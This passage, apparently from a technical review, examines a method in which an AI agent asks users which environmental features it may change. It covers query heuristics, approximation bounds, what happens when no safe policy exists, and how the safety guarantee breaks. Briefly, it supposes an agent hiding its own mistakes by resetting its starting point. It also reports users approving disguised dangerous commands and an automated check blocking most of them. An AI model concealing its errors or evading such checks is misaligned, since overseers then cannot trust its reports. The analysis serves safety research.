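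By definition, the irreducible infeasible sets are the minimal hitting sets of S_rel. A hitting set contains at least one feature from every policy, and it is minimal if removing any feature would make it miss a policy. Locking a set of features blocks every policy exactly when the set is a hitting set, and freeing any one of them makes a policy available exactly when that hitting set is minimal. Each feature in a minimal hitting set must be the only locked feature in at least one policy, whereas the published formula requires every policy to have only one locked feature. Every set that satisfies the formula is therefore an irreducible infeasible set, but some such sets don't satisfy it.

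Logicians use the same relation, which *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) states as a duality theorem for contradictory formulas. The minimal contradictory parts of a formula are the minimal hitting sets of its minimal repairs, and vice versa.

A programmer can build the list by adding one policy at a time. For {1, 2}, the minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2}. When the programmer adds {2, 3}, {2} stays because it shares a feature with the new set. {1} does not, so the programmer extends it to {1, 2} and {1, 3}, then drops {1, 2} because it contains {2}. When the programmer adds {1, 3}, {1, 3} stays and {2} is extended to {1, 2} and {2, 3}, which gives all three minimal hitting sets.

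The agent can also decide when to stop without using S_IIS. It already deletes freed features from the policies in S_rel, so it can stop as soon as one policy has no features left. This check is correct whatever formula the programmer uses, but the agent still needs S_IIS to choose good questions.

### The best plan and a tempting shortcut

Suppose that in the 2020 paper's example the user frees φ1 with probability 0.5, and φ2 and φ3 with probability 0.6 each. The best plan starts with φ1. Half the time the user locks it, and the agent can stop after one question because both routes need φ1. Otherwise the agent asks about φ2, and if the user refuses, about φ3. The average number of questions is

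1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.7

A simpler rule, which Zhang and colleagues call most-likely-policy, is to find the policy that is most likely to turn out safe and ask about the feature on it that the user is most likely to free. Both policies have a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the agent starts with φ2 or φ3. Say it picks φ2. If the user frees φ2, the agent asks about φ1 and can stop whatever the answer. If the user locks φ2, only π2 is left. The agent asks about φ3, and then, if the user frees that, about φ1. The average is

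0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (2 + 0.6 × 1) = 2.24

The shortcut goes wrong because it is based only on how the agent might succeed. A refusal on φ1 would end the search immediately, but a rule that picks the question most likely to get a yes leaves φ1 until late.

An agent could instead calculate the best plan for every example. Zhang and colleagues do this by treating the questioning as a Markov decision process, in which each state records which features are free, locked or still unknown. With n relevant features there are up to 3ⁿ such states. For 14 features that is about 4.8 million, far fewer than the 87 billion orders in which an agent could ask about them.

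There is probably no fast method that always finds the best plan for asking questions. Allen, Hellerstein and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of DNF Formulas*, study the same problem in another form. A tester must find out whether a logical formula is true, and can learn each variable's value only by paying for a test. In the agent's case, the formula is "φ1 and φ2 are free, or φ1 and φ3 are free", and each test is a question to the user. Allen and colleagues prove that finding the best testing plan is NP-hard, even if every test costs the same and every "and" joins only two variables.

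The proof can be understood through a case where the user is almost certain to lock every feature. The best plan is then to ask about the smallest set of features that blocks every route. If each route changes two features, finding that set is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them.

### The set-cover heuristic

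Since the best plan is too expensive to compute, the agent chooses each question by how much progress it should make on the two lists. The expected progress from asking about φ is

Δ_IIS(φ) = p_F(φ) × (number of sets left in S_IIS that contain φ)

Δ_rel(φ) = p_L(φ) × (number of sets left in S_rel that contain φ)

Zhang and colleagues prove that both measures are adaptive submodular. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) introduced this property for problems in which someone makes choices one at a time and sees the result of each before making the next. It requires that the expected gain from a choice never rise as more results come in. In one of the paper's examples, a new sensor adds less coverage if several working sensors already surround the spot.

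Until the agent asks about φ, its other questions cannot increase the product of p_F(φ) and the number of remaining sets that contain φ. The probability p_F(φ) stays the same because the answers are independent, and the number of sets cannot increase because the agent only crosses sets out.

This is consistent with the earlier point that questions about side effects are not submodular. That point concerned the value of the agent's plan, and permission to move b1 adds no value until the agent may also open d2. Here the agent counts obstacles, and an answer about b1 can remove an obstacle before any route is open. Golovin and Krause remark that a well-chosen substitute for the real objective is sometimes submodular when the real objective is not.

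Whether the property holds depends on the probabilities. Suppose the user probably feels the same way about all the boxes. If the user says b1 is free, then b2 is more likely to be free too, and the expected gain from asking about b2 may go up.

The set-cover heuristic adds the two measures together, each as a share of the work remaining:

h_SC(φ) = Δ_IIS(φ)/|S_IIS| + Δ_rel(φ)/|S_rel|

The agent asks about the feature with the highest score. If φ1, φ2 and φ3 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, then φ1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, while φ2 and φ3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The agent therefore asks about φ1 first, as in the best plan.

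In this example, the heuristic picks φ1 whatever the probabilities are, because φ2 and φ3 always score 0.5 and φ1 scores 1 − p_F(φ1)/2, which is more than 0.5 unless the user is certain to free it. Asking about φ1 first is a mistake if the user will almost certainly free φ1 and lock the other two. If the probabilities that φ1, φ2 and φ3 are free are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, φ1 scores 0.55, and asking about it first takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about φ2 first and then, if the user refuses, about φ3 takes 2.09. When φ2 and φ3 both have a probability of 0.1, starting with φ1 takes fewer questions on average only if p_F(φ1) is below about 0.57.

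The scores also depend on which policies are on the list. In the 2018 version of the switch example, π4 changes only d2, while π2 and π3 change d2 and a box. The boxes don't affect whether a safe policy exists, because permission to open d2 is enough. The published definition of S_rel still includes all four policies, so d2 appears in three of the four sets. Suppose the carpet is free with probability 0.6 and d2 with probability 0.4. The carpet scores 0.7 and d2 scores 0.85, so the agent asks about d2 first and needs 1.6 questions on average. If a programmer first removes every policy whose features include all of another policy's, only π1 and π4 remain. The carpet then scores 0.8 and d2 scores 0.7, and the average falls to 1.4. Policies that can be removed this way should be common on grids of carpets, where a short route often crosses all the carpets that a longer one does and a few more.

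### How far from the best plan can the heuristic be?

Zhang and colleagues expect the set-cover heuristic to do nearly as well as possible when all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because the agent then has only one list to cover. For other cases, they say a guarantee is difficult to provide, and they leave a performance bound to future work.

An earlier paper, *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013), considers a tester who has a formula written in two ways, as a list of ways to be true and as a list of conditions that must all hold. These lists correspond to S_rel and S_IIS. The paper combines them into a single target by multiplying the number of sets left in each, and the tester always picks the test with the largest expected effect on the product.

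This is the same rule as the set-cover heuristic. Let I be the number of sets left in S_IIS and R the number left in S_rel. The agent has finished when either number is 0, which is when I × R = 0. Suppose φ appears in a of the I sets and b of the R sets. If the user frees φ, the product falls by aR, and if the user locks it, the product falls by bI. The expected fall is

p_F(φ)·aR + p_L(φ)·bI = I·R × [p_F(φ)·a/I + p_L(φ)·b/R]

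The expression in square brackets is h_SC(φ). I·R is the same for every feature the agent might ask about, so both rules lead it to ask about the same feature.

The theorem by Deshpande and colleagues therefore applies to the heuristic. If the lists start with I₀ and R₀ sets, the agent asks on average at most 1 + ln(I₀R₀) times as many questions as the best plan. The proof requires S_IIS to be complete, so a programmer who uses the published formula loses both the guarantee and the stopping test.

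The theorem relies on a result by Golovin and Krause that has since been disproved. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) recounts the history. Golovin and Krause claimed in 2011 that always choosing the largest expected gain comes within a factor of 1 + ln Q of the optimum, where Q is the total to cover. Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017, and Golovin and Krause replaced the bound with its square. Harris and Nagarajan then disproved the new bound with a counterexample in which Q is 1. Both bounds then equal 1, so the greedy choice should be optimal, but it is worse than the optimum by a factor of at least 1.15. A computer search found a case where the factor is 1.3.

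The agent's guarantee still holds because these counterexamples use correlated outcomes, while the agent's features are independent by assumption. Hellerstein, Kletenik and Parthasarathy proved the original bound of 1 + ln Q for independent outcomes in 2021. If a designer drops the independence assumption but the problem remains adaptive submodular, a weaker bound of 4(1 + ln Q) holds, as Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) prove in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*.

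Al-Thani and colleagues also prove a bound on the average squared cost. This bound matters to a user who would accept three questions every time but not one on most days and twenty on others. However, its constants are large, so it is too loose to predict how many questions such a user would face.

Even the main guarantee is loose. In the two-route example, it allows an average of up to 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4, times the best possible, while the heuristic's average of 2.71 questions is only 1.3 times the best plan's 2.09. With 20 policies and 20 irreducible infeasible sets, it allows seven times the best average. S_IIS can also be very large. If 20 routes each cross two carpets of their own, each irreducible infeasible set consists of one carpet from each route, so there are 2²⁰ sets, or about a million, and the guarantee allows about 18 times the best average. Deshpande and colleagues show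 that no other way of scoring progress would make the argument work for layouts like this. However, a fast exact method exists when no two routes share a feature, as Allen and colleagues note in their survey of known results.

A different approach alternates between a procedure that picks questions that could establish ⊤ and one that picks questions that could establish ⊥. About half the questions are therefore aimed at whichever outcome is true. Allen and colleagues use a version of this to get a guarantee that doesn't need S_IIS, but the guarantee weakens as the probabilities become more extreme. For routes that change at most two features, it allows 16 times the ideal cost if every probability is 0.5, and 400 times if some probability is as low as 0.1.

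The agent's probabilities will rarely be exact. Golovin and Krause argue that a greedy rule tolerates moderate errors, because if it misjudges every gain by at most a factor of α, it still picks a question whose true gain is at least 1/α of the best. If the designer puts the chance of permission at 0.6 for every feature when it is really 0.5, the estimates of p_F and p_L are 1.2 and 0.8 times their true values, so α is at most 1.5. Wrong probabilities lead to extra questions, but they do not change which policies the agent may follow.

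### The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic

The set-cover heuristic does not account for how likely each outcome is. In the example with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, a safe policy exists only 17% of the time, yet the agent gives equal weight to both lists. Zhang and colleagues' other heuristic corrects this by estimating how many questions will remain after each possible answer.

The estimate starts from a lower bound. If no single question is expected to cover more than m sets, and a plan covers N sets on average, then the plan needs at least N/m questions on average. Adaptive submodularity is what makes this valid, because it ensures that later questions can't be expected to cover more than m either. With probability P[⊤] a safe policy exists, and any plan must then cover the whole of S_IIS. This gives

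ICR_IIS = P[⊤] × |S_IIS| / (largest Δ_IIS of any feature)

The same argument for the other list gives

ICR_rel = P[⊥] × |S_rel| / (largest Δ_rel of any feature)

Each of these is a lower bound on the average number of questions still to come. Zhang and colleagues add them to get the inverse coverage ratio, ICR. The agent then scores a feature by averaging over the user's two possible answers:

h_ICR(φ) = p_F(φ) × ICR(if φ is free) + p_L(φ) × ICR(if φ is locked)

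A lower score is better. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

| Question | Answer | Probability | ICR_IIS | ICR_rel | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | free | 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 3.70 |
| φ1 | locked | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| φ2 | free | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| φ2 | locked | 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.21 |

The weighted averages are about 3.33 for φ1 and 1.21 for φ2, so the agent first asks about φ2 (or φ3, which has the same score). This leads to the plan that takes 2.09 questions on average. With the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, φ1 scores 1.10 and φ2 scores 2.16, so the agent correctly starts with φ1.

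Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is not a lower bound. A single question can make progress on both lists, so the two parts overlap. After φ1, the true average number of remaining questions is 1.71, about half the score of 3.33. Using the larger of the two parts instead of their sum would give a lower bound. In this example, that bound is 1.71 for φ1 and 1.01 for φ2, much closer to the true figures of 1.71 and 1.09. Zhang and colleagues do not test this variant, and the sum already picks the right question here.

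The heuristic takes more computation because the agent has to find P[⊤] and P[⊥]. Zhang and colleagues go through every way the user could divide the unknown features into free and locked, and check whether a safe policy exists in each. With 14 features there are 16,384 divisions, and the number doubles with each extra feature. For larger problems, a designer could estimate the probabilities by drawing random sets of answers.

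### The 2020 tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the heuristics on a 6 × 6 grid with five randomly placed walls. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to turn off a switch in the top-right. Unlike in the 2018 tests, it can't move diagonally, and there is no carpet-free path along the edge to guarantee a safe route. Each carpet is an unknown feature. They compared these rules:

| Rule | How the agent chooses a feature |
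|---|---|
| Optimal | Computes the best plan over all sequences of answers |
| Set-cover | Highest h_SC |
| Set-cover, one list only | Highest progress on S_IIS alone, or on S_rel alone |
| Inverse coverage ratio | Lowest h_ICR |
| Most-likely-policy | Likeliest feature on the likeliest policy |
| Probability maximisation | Scores features by the probability that a safe policy exists, that none exists, or a combination of the two |

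In the first experiment, they placed between 10 and 14 carpets and drew each carpet's probability of being free at random between 0 and 1. They ran 200 trials for each setting, with new walls and carpets every time. Both their heuristics asked nearly as few questions as the optimal plan and fewer than the other rules. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic came closer to the optimum and took only slightly longer to compute. At 14 carpets, the optimal method took about 41 seconds per question, a long wait for a user between yes-or-no questions.

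The second experiment kept the number of carpets at 14 and drew the probabilities from narrower ranges (0 to 0.5, 0.1 to 0.6 and so on). The two heuristics stayed close to the optimum throughout. Of the single-list rules, covering S_IIS alone did well only when the user was likely to free most carpets, and covering S_rel alone did well only when the user was likely to lock them. If a designer knows that a user is easy-going or strict, one of these simpler rules may be enough.

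Probability maximisation nearly matched the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment but did much worse for some of the narrower ranges. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. One likely reason is that the method's score multiplies the chance of an answer by the chance of the matching outcome. A carpet that the user is almost certain to lock can then score well when a safe policy probably doesn't exist, even if hardly any route crosses it.

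The final test used the 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets. Because its five-second search could leave its two lists incomplete, the agent solved the linear program to decide when to stop asking. Computing the optimal plan was infeasible, so Zhang and colleagues compared the heuristics with an "oracle" that knows the user's wishes in advance and asks only the questions needed to establish the outcome. The results were similar to those of the earlier tests, and the inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic came closest to the oracle.

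No real agent could match the oracle, so comparing a heuristic with it makes the heuristic look worse than it is. In the two-route example with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the oracle asks one question when the user locks φ1 and two when the user frees it, an average of 1.5, while the best possible plan averages 1.7. The gap can be much wider. Deshpande and colleagues give a family of problems in which the oracle's average stays constant while the best plan's keeps growing with the number of features. The large-grid test therefore ranks the heuristics against one another but cannot show how close any of them is to the best plan.

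The error in the formula for S_IIS may also have affected the results. Random carpets and walls can easily produce layouts like the two linked rooms. If the code used the formula as printed, the agent would sometimes have stopped too early on the small grids, and the reported number of questions would be too low for any rule that relied on the list. On the large grid, the linear program would have prevented early stopping, but the agent might still have chosen worse questions.

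The simulated users were also ideal for the method, because each freed carpets independently, with exactly the probabilities the agent assumed. The experiments are good evidence that the two heuristics come close to the best plan when the agent's beliefs about the user are accurate, but Zhang and colleagues did not test them with inaccurate beliefs.

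## When no safe policy exists

If the user's answers leave no permitted route to the goal, the agent in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method stops and reports "No safe policy exists." It doesn't look for the least harmful of the forbidden routes.

In the 2020 version of the switch example, which has no long detour, the agent stops once the user has locked the carpet and d2, possibly after asking about only two of the seven unknown features.

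### What the agent can tell the user

By this point the agent knows something it doesn't report, that every route to the switch either dirties the carpet or opens d2, whatever the user thinks about the boxes. If its model is right, this is certain, because the linear program has no solution even if every feature the agent hasn't asked about is free to change. The agent doesn't know whether the user would have let it move a box.

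The carpet and d2 form an irreducible infeasible set. The agent already uses such sets to choose its questions, and they could also serve as explanations. This is an inference from the definition, and Zhang and colleagues neither propose nor test it. The set includes no lock that is beside the point, and lifting either lock makes a safe route possible again, provided the user agrees to whatever else that route changes. With the values invented earlier, the agent could offer this choice:

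| Lock the user could lift | Route | Further permission needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpet | π1 | none | −2 |
| d2 | π2 | b1 | −4 |
| d2 | π3 | b2 | −5 |

The user might well reconsider, because they answered the questions one at a time. Someone who refuses to let the agent change the carpet may assume that it can use the door, and may then refuse the door without remembering that the carpet was the only other way. If they now unlock one feature, the agent moves it to the free set and continues, still changing nothing without permission.

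The user may also have refused changes to a feature that turns out not to matter, such as b1, before refusing d2 and the carpet. To find the locked features that matter, the agent can treat each one in turn as free and check whether a route opens. If none does, as with b1, the agent leaves that feature out of the explanation and keeps it free in the remaining checks. Each check takes one linear program, so the agent doesn't need a complete list of irreducible infeasible sets.

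However, b1 really is still locked, so the agent should add that lifting the lock on d2 would help only if it could also move b2. If the user had ruled out moving either box at the start, lifting the lock on d2 alone would not make a safe policy possible, and the agent should name the carpet instead.

### Is stopping any use?

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) raise the main objection to stopping in their survey of research on side effects, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They argue that an agent that stops is unsuitable where people expect it to finish its task and minimize unavoidable side effects. In one of their examples, a car splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles, and every road has puddles. Most passengers would still want the car to make the trip.

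People seem to tolerate mild side effects. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, analysed 180 survey responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. About 77% of respondents would tolerate a robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and 57% would tolerate a car that brakes hard at stop signs. This supports the objection for side effects that nobody has ruled out, but it is weak evidence about locked features because the respondents had not forbidden anything.

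A lock forbids a change without showing how much the user would mind it. The answer "locked" is the same for a doormat and a priceless vase, so an agent that chose which ban to break would be guessing at the preferences it had asked about. Stopping leaves that decision with the user. It causes little trouble here because the agent has not set off yet, and the user has just answered a question and is probably still available. A car that meets its first puddle halfway through a journey is in a harder position.

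Users will still lock some features that they would be willing to trade off. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on ranking one objective strictly above another, notes that such rankings suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that these may be less common in practice. A user who would accept a dirty carpet if there were no other way can't say so when the only answers are "free" and "locked", so the agent has good reason to explain what the locks rule out. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues observes that users may accept a side effect once they learn that it is unavoidable, and the Michigan agent can tell them so before it does any damage.

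### Putting the task first

The survey's own researchers offer an alternative in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020). Their agent ranks its task above avoiding side effects, but it may give up a limited amount of task value, called the slack (δ), to reduce them. It works as follows:

1. The agent learns a penalty for each side effect from human feedback or from its own exploration.
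2. It finds the best value it can get for the task, ignoring side effects.
3. Among the policies whose value is within δ of that best value, it follows the one with the lowest expected penalty.

To estimate how much slack the agent needs, the designer disables every action that has a side effect and solves the problem again. The drop in value is the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid side effects altogether. If the problem then has no solution, the estimate is infinite, and the user has to choose the slack.

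Suppose the penalties in the switch example are 10 for dirtying the carpet, 4 for opening d2 and 1 for moving a box. With a slack of 2, the agent can follow π2 and incur a penalty of 5. With any smaller slack, it crosses the carpet and incurs a penalty of 10. Either way, it changes something the user has locked, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a task with unavoidable side effects. A simulated agent had to push a box across a 15 × 15 grid as quickly as possible, and every path to the goal crossed a surface that the box damages. The penalty was 10 for severe damage and 5 for mild damage. The researchers set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost and averaged the results over 100 trials. Most kinds of human feedback worked about as well as they had when the agent could avoid damage entirely.

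Feedback in which the simulated human disapproved of every damaging action did worse, because the agent could not tell mild damage from severe. The Michigan agent's questions have the same limitation, so minimising damage after a refusal would require a different kind of answer. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an agent that learns penalties for damage by choosing the most informative type of feedback to request.

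The designer also has to be careful about how the agent applies the slack. The 2022 article's rule lets the agent take any action whose task value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best action in that state, so the losses over a whole run add up to at most δ. But a detour often uses up the whole loss in one decision. In the earlier example, the detour is worth 0.9 less than crossing the carpet, so the estimated slack is 0.9. With γ at 0.9, the limit in each state is only 0.09, and the agent crosses the carpet. It would need a slack of 9 to take the detour. The designer can avoid this with a linear program over occupancies that minimises the total penalty and requires the value of the whole plan to be within δ of the best.

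Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. For critical ones, they say the agent would be expected to put avoiding side effects first, reversing the method's ranking. With that reversed ranking and no slack, an agent facing an unavoidable side effect would stay where it was, since doing nothing causes no damage. This is the same behavior as the Michigan agent's stopping.

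### Changing the room, the permission or the goal

Three other ways out keep the guarantee, because the agent still changes nothing without the user's permission.

The user can rearrange the room, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call environment shaping. In their version, the agent shows the user some sample runs of its plan, and the user estimates the damage. If the damage is more than the user will tolerate, the user makes a change, such as moving a vase or laying a protective sheet over a rug. The user picks the change that prevents the most damage after subtracting the cost of making it. The agent then plans again, and the user undoes the change if it stops the agent from completing its task.

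In box-pushing tests with 24 possible changes, a simulated user needed to see at most five sample runs to find a change that prevented the damage, even when the agent could not have avoided the damage without one. Real people seem fairly willing to help. In the household robot survey, 74% said they would put down a protective sheet, and 64% of those said they would pay $10 for it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's agent has no information about side effects, so if no change helps, it goes ahead and causes them, whereas the Michigan agent would wait.

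In the switch example, the user could cover the carpet, and the designer would update the model so that crossing it no longer makes it dirty. The user could also shut the cat in another room and open d2 before the agent starts. The agent could then walk through d2 as freely as through d1, though it would still need permission to move a box. The list of blocking locks also helps the user decide what to rearrange, since changing anything else would not help. The user must be able to control the environment, however, and a permanent change can interfere with later tasks.

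The agent can also ask for a narrower permission, for example to open d2 and close it again afterward, as with the revertible doors that Zhang and colleagues describe. A user who refused because they didn't want d2 left open could agree to that, but one who fears that the cat will escape as soon as the door opens can still refuse. Because richer permissions make planning much slower, the agent could ask for them only on features in the blocking set. A narrower permission would not help with the carpet unless the agent can also clean it.

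A narrower permission keeps the guarantee only if the agent enforces its condition exactly. If the model includes some chance that d2 will jam open, no policy that opens d2 is certain to close it, so the linear program should reject every such policy.

Finally, the user can lower the goal requirement. The threshold δ_G limits the length of a route (to 21 steps in the earlier example where runs end on arrival), so "No safe policy exists" may mean only that the safe route takes 30 steps. To find out, the agent can solve one more program that keeps the user's locks, drops the threshold and maximises the occupancy of the goal states. If the maximum is zero, no route of any length satisfies the locks. If it is 0.042 and transitions are deterministic, there is a 30-step route, and the agent can ask the user to accept that length and grant any permissions the route still needs.

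If a goal has several parts, the user can also settle for some of them. For example, a cleaning robot that may not open the study door can clean the other rooms. Neither change lets the agent alter a locked feature.

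## Where the guarantee stops holding

The guarantee that the agent will leave locked features alone depends on correct information from the designer and the user. If the agent's model of the world is wrong or omits something the user cares about, or if the user says "free" by mistake, the linear program still returns a policy that meets every constraint, but the agent can do damage by following it. When the answer to one question implies the answer to another, or when the agent takes shortcuts in choosing a question, it asks unnecessary questions or takes a slower route, but it stays within its permissions. The method also assumes that only the agent changes the world and that permission is a plain yes or no. If either assumption is false, the result can be harmless or dangerous.

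### A wrong model

The agent can misjudge an outcome's probability and still be safe, as long as its model does not set that probability to zero. Suppose b2 is leaning against b1, but the model treats the boxes as separate. The user frees b1 and d2 and locks b2. The agent follows π2, expecting to visit only states that obey the rule, but when it moves b1, b2 falls over.

The agent can notice this failure, because it arrives in a state to which its plan gave zero occupancy and for which it has no action. It is better for the agent to stop and report than to take a default action, since reaching the state shows that the model is wrong. The agent notices only after b2 has fallen, and only if it can see the box. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues classes both Michigan methods as suited to side effects that the agent can observe.

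The designer can prevent some of these accidents by listing what might happen. Rough probabilities are enough, as long as they are well above the solver's rounding tolerance, which is often around one in a million. But no list will be complete because, as the survey points out, describing an open-world environment perfectly is generally infeasible, and many systems end up in settings their designers didn't test.

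### A missing feature

Locking features when the agent doesn't know whether it may change them protects only the features in its model. If the model leaves out the cat, for example, no constraint protects the cat, and the agent never asks about it. Even after harming the cat, the agent detects nothing wrong, because everything its model represents went as planned.

The survey describes a real case from South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, mistaking it for dust. The problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. A designer who had never pictured someone sleeping on the floor would not have listed the sleeper's hair as a feature, so the robot could not have asked about it.

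One repair is to let people point at trouble without having to name a feature. In work by Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a person watches simulated flights of a small drone and stops any that look unsafe. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, turns the stopped flights into a region to avoid:

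1. Collect the N states at which the person stopped a flight.
2. For each one, find the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others.
3. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as a radius r, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.
4. Treat any state within r of a flagged state as suspect.

On average, the suspect region then contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the unsafe states that the same controller would reach in future. With 25 flagged states and ε = 0.1, k is 24. With 25 states, ε can be no smaller than 1/26, or about 4%. A refined version also uses the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

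In one simulation, the drone's controller did not know about the obstacles in the room and crashed in 52% of runs. Feldman and colleagues used 25 of the crashes to build the region, and added a backup controller that steered the drone towards a recorded safe flight whenever its plan entered the region. Crashes fell to 14%. When they instead gave the original controller the region as a hard constraint, it still crashed in 32% of runs, mostly at the corners of obstacles. The region describes where the original controller failed, and a controller that avoids it fails in new places. The 1 − ε guarantee would therefore not carry over if someone added such a region to the Michigan agent's linear program as a set of forbidden states.

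For the hardware tests, one of the researchers flagged 52 of 100 simulated flights, and the drone then made 30 real flights over six routes. It flew higher above a table and no longer tried to go through a ladder. This shows the method can copy one attentive judge who knows the system well. For judges who disagree, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a region for each person and avoiding all of the regions. In a shared house, the Michigan agent could similarly treat a feature as free only if everyone has freed it.

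The method can't predict a kind of failure that nobody has flagged. When all the flagged crashes came from flights that started in one half of the room, the drone missed many more of the dangers in the other half. When a quarter of those flights started in the other half, the miss rate stayed close to its 5% target. So a cat would remain at risk of escaping until someone had seen it happen, preferably in a simulation.

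Two papers from 2026 also calibrate an agent's caution from observed harm, so the agent needs neither a model of the world nor a list of features. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and a more ambitious, untested one. It caps how many times more likely the agent may be than the safe policy to take an action, and uses data from the safe policy to set the cap so that the expected rate of violations stays below a level the user chooses. In the switch example, if the safe policy always takes the long detour, its probability of crossing the carpet is zero, so the agent's must be zero too. The agent would never learn that it may cross, although it could find out by asking a single question.

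Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalise an agent for departing from a cautious default action and adjust the penalty's weight over time. With a target violation rate of 5%, one violation raises the weight as much as 19 harmless steps lower it, which keeps the long-run rate near the target. Both papers guarantee only a low rate of harm, which is not enough for a user who has locked a feature and so asked for no harm at all.

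### A mistaken answer

Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume in their 2020 paper that the user understands the features the agent asks about. But a user who hears "May I move b1?" may picture a small nudge, while the agent plans to push the box across the room and leave it there. The survey calls finding descriptions that people can interpret largely an open problem. The Michigan agent can be more specific because DomPolicies has already computed what it would do after each possible set of answers. It could ask "May I push b1 two cells to the left and leave it there?" and then treat any other move of b1 as locked.

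Asking about effects is already better than what many current tools do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and file systems, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80, the agent acted without any review, often because the user had switched the prompts off.

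The method needs careful answers even when its questions are clear, and the Michigan experiments cannot show whether people would give them. Zhang and colleagues ran all of their tests on simulated grids, with a program answering the questions, so the tests did not include the mistakes people make when they are tired, confused or in a hurry.

Real users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

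Combining the automated check with the testers' approval would hardly have helped. Of the 1,053 commands, 116 passed the automated check, and the testers refused only six of those, so 110 would have passed both. Anthropic was making the case for its automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Still, indifference alone seems unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

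In the Michigan method, a user who approves a dangerous request tells the agent that a locked feature is free, and the agent cannot detect the mistake. The same experiment gives some support for asking few questions, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. But even 17% is very low, so asking few questions would not be enough to protect the user.

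People may pay more attention to a question about a whole plan than to one about a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its individual requests, though they may reject plans for many reasons besides danger. A designer could also word the question so that a careless answer is the safe one. If the agent asks "Should I keep off the carpet?" and someone says yes without thinking, the worst result is an unnecessary detour.

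### Changes the agent did not make

The 2020 paper also assumes that features stay as they are unless the agent changes them. Suppose someone else in the house might open d3. If the model includes that possibility, every policy has some chance of reaching a state where d3 is open, even if the agent never goes near the door. The zero constraint applies no matter who opened the door, so the program has no solution and the agent reports that no safe policy exists. If the model leaves the other person out, the agent has no planned action when it finds d3 open. In both cases the agent does no damage but doesn't do its task.

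The designer can fix this by recording who made the change. They lock "the agent has opened d3", which only the agent's actions can make true, instead of "d3 is open". The model also has to count indirect effects as the agent's doing, such as when opening d1 creates a draught that blows d3 open.

The agent could more simply replan from the current state and treat it as the new starting point, but this can hide its own mistakes. If it knocked over b2 and then reset its starting point, it would accept the fallen box as normal and carry on.

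An answer can also become wrong when the surroundings change. The user may say d2 is free while the cat is shut upstairs, and the cat may then come down. The feature is still on the agent's free list, so the agent opens the door. To prevent this, the designer can include the cat's location in the model or make permissions expire.

An agent can also do harm by preventing a change. If it parks in a doorway and keeps the cat from coming in, every listed feature keeps its initial value, so the rule is satisfied.

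### Permission that isn't yes or no

Zhang and colleagues mention a user who lets interior doors stay open as long as exterior doors such as d3 stay closed. Under the yes-or-no assumption, this user might say d2 is free to change while picturing d3 closed, and say d3 is free to change while picturing d2 closed. The agent may then open both doors at once, even though the user answered honestly.

The designer could add a feature for each risky pair, such as "d2 and d3 are both open". Each new feature starts out false and unknown, so the agent treats it as locked until the user says otherwise. The list of dominating policies shows which pairs to add. The switch example needs only two, b1 with d2 and b2 with d2, because no dominating policy changes any other pair of unknown features.

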